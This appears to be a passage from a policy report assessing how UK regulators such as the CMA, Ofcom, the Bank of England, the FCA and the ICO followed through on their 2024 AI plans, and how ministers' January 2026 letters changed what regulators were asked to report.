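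In March 2023, the MHRA, the Care Quality Commission and two other health bodies launched a joint service that sets out which rules developers and users of AI in health and social care must follow. The MHRA also works with the other health regulators on safety problems that involve several products or professionals.

The main new service for companies was the DRCF's AI and Digital Hub. In late March 2024, Ofcom was still preparing for the launch, and by 29 April the CMA had reported that the pilot had started. Companies could submit cross-regulatory questions through the DRCF's website and get informal, tailored advice. The DRCF also planned to publish an archive of case studies so that other firms could learn from the answers.

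The Hub was meant to give innovators more confidence and get products to market sooner. Neither Ofcom nor the CMA gave a target for how many firms it should help or how much time it should save them, which would make it hard to judge whether the pilot succeeded.

The DRCF's Hub was a sensible response to the problem faced by AI Fairness Insurance Limited, the white paper's fictional insurer. The DRCF's members could together advise such a company on data protection, consumer and financial services law. But the EHRC, which is responsible for equality law, isn't a member, so the company would probably still need its own lawyers to advise on whether its algorithm discriminates unlawfully.

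The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee worried that overlapping remits would confuse consumers, developers and the regulators themselves. It wanted the government's review of gaps in regulators' powers to propose joint investigations, a simpler way for one regulator to refer a case to another, and more information sharing. These measures would go well beyond roundtables and joint research. A referral system could help someone like Priya, the refused loan applicant.

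Dawes also favoured a government team to look for gaps between regulators. But the committee pointed out that no time remained before the election to change any regulator's powers, whatever the review found.

Its most contentious proposal was that the government's planned steering committee should guide regulators through overlaps and, "where necessary", direct them, while respecting their independence. The committee probably could not always do both. Suppose the FCA wanted banks to keep data on customers' ethnicity to test their models for bias, and the ICO thought they were keeping too much. If the steering committee settled the dispute, a body that included government officials would be telling an independent regulator how to apply its own law. If it could only advise, the banks might get conflicting answers from the two regulators.

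On 1 May, DSIT still described the steering committee as a proposal, and techUK was waiting for an update on it and for a "stronger sense of strategic direction" from government.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights met on 4 February 2026 to discuss whether regulators could protect people from harms caused by AI. Its members heard that regulators still needed more funding and closer cooperation, and that a lack of resources was the greatest hurdle to regulating AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

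## Risks named, actions promised and what was delivered

In their annex, ministers also asked regulators which AI risks they saw and what they planned to do over the next twelve months. These plans are the easiest part of the updates to check against what happened. Regulators mostly kept their promises to study AI and advise firms about it, though often late. Their promises to enforce the law were more cautious than they first sound, and the results are harder to see.

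| Regulator | Promised in spring 2024 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bank and FCA | Third survey of machine learning in finance | Survey in 2024 |
| Bank | Possible AI consortium | Consortium with the FCA from May 2025 |
| CMA | Paper on AI chips; autumn 2024 update on foundation models | Neither on the CMA's project page in December 2025 |
| Ofcom | Research on detecting synthetic media | Two papers on deepfakes by June 2026 |
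| CMA and ICO | Joint statement on foundation models | Joint article in March 2025 |
| ICO | Work on generative AI and biometric classification | Policy positions on generative AI; no outcome found on biometrics |
| FCA | Possible AI sandbox | Two testing services by April 2026 |
| CMA | Closer merger review of AI partnerships | Five reviews, with no full-scale investigation by March 2025 |
| CMA | Use of new digital markets powers | Investigations under way by March 2025 |

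### Large firms and their AI partnerships

The CMA was most worried that a few of the largest technology firms would shape AI markets to suit themselves. Firms that control what developers need, such as computing power, could keep it from rivals. Firms with a strong position in a market such as search could steer customers towards their own models. Partnerships with AI developers could extend the power these firms already had. The worry was well founded, because Google was active in eight of the nine parts of the AI supply chain that the CMA charted, from computing power to office software, and Microsoft was active in seven.

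The CMA promised to step up its use of merger control to examine AI partnerships. In December 2023, it had already invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA then opened reviews of four more: Microsoft's partnerships with Mistral AI and Inflection AI, and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

The CMA took almost fifteen months to decide on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. On 5 March 2025 it found that the partnership did not qualify for investigation under the merger provisions of the Enterprise Act 2002, according to *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). Joel Bamford, an executive director at the CMA, explained that Microsoft had not moved from "material influence" over OpenAI to de facto control. He warned against reading the decision as a finding that the partnership raised no competition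 concerns, as ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reported. By then none of the partnerships had met the threshold for a full merger investigation, according to the news site PYMNTS.

The CMA did what it had promised, which was mainly to determine which partnerships the merger rules cover. It had warned in 2024 that some arrangements outside those rules might be harmful. But its biggest concern remained largely unaddressed, because it could not use merger law to examine whether Microsoft's existing influence over a leading AI developer harmed competition.

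The CMA's new digital markets powers suit this problem better, because they depend on a firm's market position and don't require a deal. The bill then before Parliament would let the CMA give a firm "strategic market status" if it had substantial and entrenched market power and a strategic position in a digital activity. The CMA could then set rules for the firm's conduct, observe its algorithms and in some cases test them. The CMA named computing power, mobile ecosystems, search and productivity software as possible areas for using these powers, but did not commit to any of them.

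The CMA had these powers by early 2025. That March it was already working with the ICO on strategic market status investigations, according to *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models* (Almond and Hayter, 2025).

That article, which the DRCF published on 25 March 2025, also appears to be the joint statement on foundation models that the CMA had promised. Stephen Almond wrote it for the ICO and Will Hayter for the CMA. It is narrower than the CMA had suggested in 2024, and deals mainly with whether developers should release models openly, so that anyone can download and modify them, or control access to them. Almond and Hayter wrote that neither regulator favours either approach.

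Almond and Hayter's practical advice was more useful. A developer that openly releases a model trained on personal data can't control what others do with it, so it may need licence terms that require compliance and must be able to show that those terms work. A developer that keeps its model closed can monitor misuse through technical controls, but must still give its business customers enough information about the model. The two also warned firms not to use an overly strict reading of data protection law to keep data from competitors. This warning is one of the few times two regulators jointly addressed the CMA's worry about inputs.

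The CMA had promised a paper on chips and an autumn update. In December 2025 its web page for the project, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), listed neither, and the timetable there still ended on 16 April 2024. The CMA did sign a joint statement with the European Commission and two US agencies in July 2024 about the danger of a few firms controlling essential AI inputs, as JD Supra's *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024) noted. It now says only that it may publish further AI updates "from time to time".

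### Deepfakes and other risks in communications

Ofcom named three risks that cut across telecoms, broadcasting and online services:

- Synthetic media: people can use AI to make child sexual abuse material, disinformation and convincing scams.
- Personalisation: AI may push harmful content at users, make public service news harder to find, or let companies charge customers different prices for the same service.
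- Security and resilience: criminals may use AI to write malware or find weak points in networks, and badly built models may contribute to outages.

Most of Ofcom's plan for 2024/25 consisted of research, monitoring and talks with industry. Ofcom made some firmer commitments, such as drawing up codes of practice for online services. It also said it would investigate security breaches reported by telecoms companies and check whether AI had played a part. It is unclear whether Ofcom found any such cases.

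Ofcom followed up its research on synthetic media with two discussion papers on deepfakes, which it described in its annual AI update in June 2026 (Ofcom, 2026). In the first, it listed a dozen methods that companies could already use against deepfakes, such as filtering a model's output or lowering the search ranking of sites that host them. For the second, its staff tested how far someone could remove common watermarks from images, and Ofcom concluded that watermarks needed to be harder to tamper with.

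Turning the research into rules took longer. Ofcom used the findings in a draft code on fraudulent advertising, which it planned to publish for consultation in summer 2026, more than two years after the original plan.

By June 2026, Ofcom had become the first national regulator to open a formal investigation into X's Grok chatbot, over sexualised imagery. This was Ofcom's most forceful action, and it was not in that plan. The imagery was an example of the first risk on its 2024 list, so Ofcom had identified the danger correctly. But an investigation like this starts when something goes wrong, so a twelve-month plan is a poor guide to how much enforcement will follow.

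### Finance, data protection and medical devices

The Bank was mainly concerned about the financial system as a whole. Woods and Breeden warned that AI could increase cyber risk and amplify herding, where many firms buy or sell the same assets at once. Many firms might also come to rely on the same model, so one flaw would affect them all. They did not think the danger was immediate, because most uses firms had found for large language models were fairly low-risk, such as searching for information.

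The Bank promised to run a third survey of machine learning with the FCA and to analyse the risks to financial stability, and said it might set up a new consortium with industry. It ran the survey in 2024 and two years later was preparing a fourth. The AI Consortium followed in May 2025, according to a letter that deputy governors Breeden and Woods (2026) sent to ministers on 1 April. Its members are studying firms' dependence on outside model suppliers and how AI could speed up contagion in markets, both close to the dangers the Bank named in 2024. The consortium was due to publish a report during 2026. Breeden and Woods did not tell ministers what the stability analysis had found.

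The FCA took part in the survey and was considering an AI sandbox, a controlled setting where firms can test products with a regulator's support. It now offers the Supercharged Sandbox and AI Live Testing. Most firms at the Bank's round tables in late 2025 saw no case for a separate Bank sandbox and considered the FCA's services sufficient.

On the day it published its AI update, the FCA announced plans to focus on Big Tech and issued a statement on the data imbalance between those companies and financial firms, according to LexBlog. This overlaps with the CMA's concern about large firms' control of inputs. A sandbox can help a bank test a fraud model but does little about a technology company's data advantage.

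The ICO started a series of consultations on generative AI in January 2024, before ministers asked for updates. It planned another on biometric classification, according to PDP Journals' *Emerging approaches to the regulation and enforcement of AI use*. Biometric classification sorts people by traits such as age or mood, for example from their faces. The ICO completed the generative AI series and published its policy positions, but left some issues for further work. No outcome can be found for the biometric consultation.

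The MHRA promised to reform the device regulations and to use a trial scheme, the AI Airlock, to test ways of regulating AI devices. It could run the scheme itself, but new regulations depended on ministers and Parliament. The general letter that ministers sent to regulators in January 2026 gives no outcome for either promise. In it, ministers did ask for approval processes that work for AI products that are regularly updated after approval. This is clearly a problem for a medical regulator, because a manufacturer may want to change a diagnostic model soon after it has been checked.

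### A new government and a new request

The UK government had promised to review the updates, but in February 2026 DSIT's page for them still had no review on it.

Labour replaced the Conservatives in government after the July 2024 election and continued to rely on existing regulators. In its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, the new government asked regulators to report on their approach to AI, including how their work supports AI innovation, according to Ofcom (2025).

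Unlike its first update, Ofcom's response, published on 6 June 2025, concentrated on opportunities, such as live captions for broadcasters and better routes for parcel deliveries, and gave only a high-level summary of risks. Ofcom stressed that companies could use AI without asking its permission. It also described how its data on the radio spectrum could help train AI models, and how equipment makers could explore using AI in mobile networks at a test site it runs with the Digital Catapult.

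Ofcom still considered synthetic media, personalisation, and security and resilience the most relevant risks. Outside experts and industry had told it that companies would benefit directly from AI, while the risks would fall mainly on consumers. If that is right, a regulator that measures its success by companies' adoption of AI could miss much of the harm.

A year later, Ofcom described the Action Plan as having asked regulators to demonstrate how they support the government's growth agenda. In the same update, it declared a "bias against intervention" but said it was willing to act promptly where necessary. The security risk it had listed in 2024 had also become more pressing. Anthropic's preview of Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, caused widespread concern, and Ofcom then worked with the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre to brief companies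 on the cyber security implications.

Ofcom published AI updates in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so for Ofcom the exercise became regular reporting. AI also probably matters more each year, since the share of UK adults who told Ofcom they used AI tools rose from 31% in 2024 to 54% in its 2026 research.

### The letters of January 2026

The second ministerial request was more organised than the one in the Action Plan. On 28 January 2026 Liz Kendall, the Science Secretary, and Peter Kyle, the Business Secretary, wrote to 19 regulators, in some cases jointly with other ministers. They used a published template, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* (Kendall and Kyle, 2026), to ask each regulator to produce a plan by May 2026 and then report every year on how its approach had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth.

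The new questions differ from the 2024 annex in several ways:

| Subject | 2024 letters | 2026 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Explain how the regulator applies the five principles | Plan how to enable safe AI innovation |
| Risks | Describe work to understand, assess and manage them | No separate question |
| Staff, skills and budget | Compare them with needs, in numbers if possible | No question |
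| Guidance | How the principles interact with existing law | How existing rules apply to AI uses |
| Approvals, data sets and sandboxes | No specific question | Suggested steps for the plan |
| Later reporting | Plans for the next twelve months | Annual report with outcomes, metrics and lessons learned |
| Government's part | Regulator decides form and substance | Regulator works closely with DSIT and its sponsor department |

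The 2026 request is clearly better than the 2024 one in one respect, because ministers asked for yearly results and "transparent metrics" instead of a single update. Regular figures would have made most of the 2024 promises much easier to check.

Ministers' decision to drop the question about capability, which regulators had answered badly in 2024, is harder to defend, because a regulator needs staff to write guidance and run a sandbox as well as to investigate firms. Ministers also left out the five principles and the possible legal duty to have due regard to them. In 2024, Donelan and Badenoch had wanted the updates to help industry prepare, government coordinate and civil society scrutinise. In 2026, ministers presented AI mainly as a way to raise productivity and growth, although they accepted that people would adopt it only if they trusted its safety.

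The recipients changed too. Ten of the thirteen bodies from 2024 appear on the new list, counting the PRA as the Bank. DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026) names nine others:

- Transport: the Civil Aviation Authority and the Office of Rail and Road.
- Health: the Care Quality Commission, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and the Health Research Authority.
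- Environment and water: Natural England, the Environment Agency and Ofwat.
- Pensions: the Pensions Regulator.

The aviation and care regulators were missing from the 2024 collection, so their inclusion fills an obvious gap. The Transport Secretary joined in sending the letter to the aviation authority (Alexander, Kendall and Kyle, 2026, *AI-driven innovation*).

Ofcom, the EHRC and the ONR are not among the 19 bodies that ministers asked about removing barriers to AI. DSIT and DBT explained that the 19 work in sectors where AI has the most potential. Ofcom published its update anyway. The omission of the EHRC matters more, because it is responsible for discrimination law and ministers did not ask what it would need to deal with biased systems.

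Kanishka Narayan, a DSIT minister, told Parliament on 3 March 2026 that the plans should include "clear, ambitious goals". The template, however, only lists steps that regulators could include and sets no target for AI adoption or safety.

### The Bank's reply

The Bank and the PRA replied on 1 April, well before the template's deadline. Breeden and Woods listed their plans for 2026, including the fourth survey, the consortium's report and further round tables with firms. The PRA had made AI one of its supervisory priorities for the year, so supervisors would raise it with the firms they oversee. In October 2025 it had discussed with chief risk officers from some of the largest firms how its model-risk principles apply to AI, including explainability and independent checks.

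The Bank was less keen on new guidance. Most participants at its round tables in late 2025 saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific guidance or rules. As in the 2022 consultation, these views came from regulated firms, and consumers might have answered differently.

The reply describes reasonably well what the Bank was already doing, but it is much thinner as a plan for innovation. It contains no target or measure of success. It also doesn't mention making data sets available to AI developers, one of the steps in the ministers' template, though departments could adjust the template for each regulator.

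Breeden and Woods proposed to use the PRA's existing business plan and annual report for annual reporting on AI. Ministers had expressly allowed this, and it means the PRA doesn't have to write another document. In 2024 DSIT put all the regulators' responses on one web page, but if other regulators do the same as the PRA, anyone comparing their progress will have to search up to 19 sets of corporate reports for the passages on AI.
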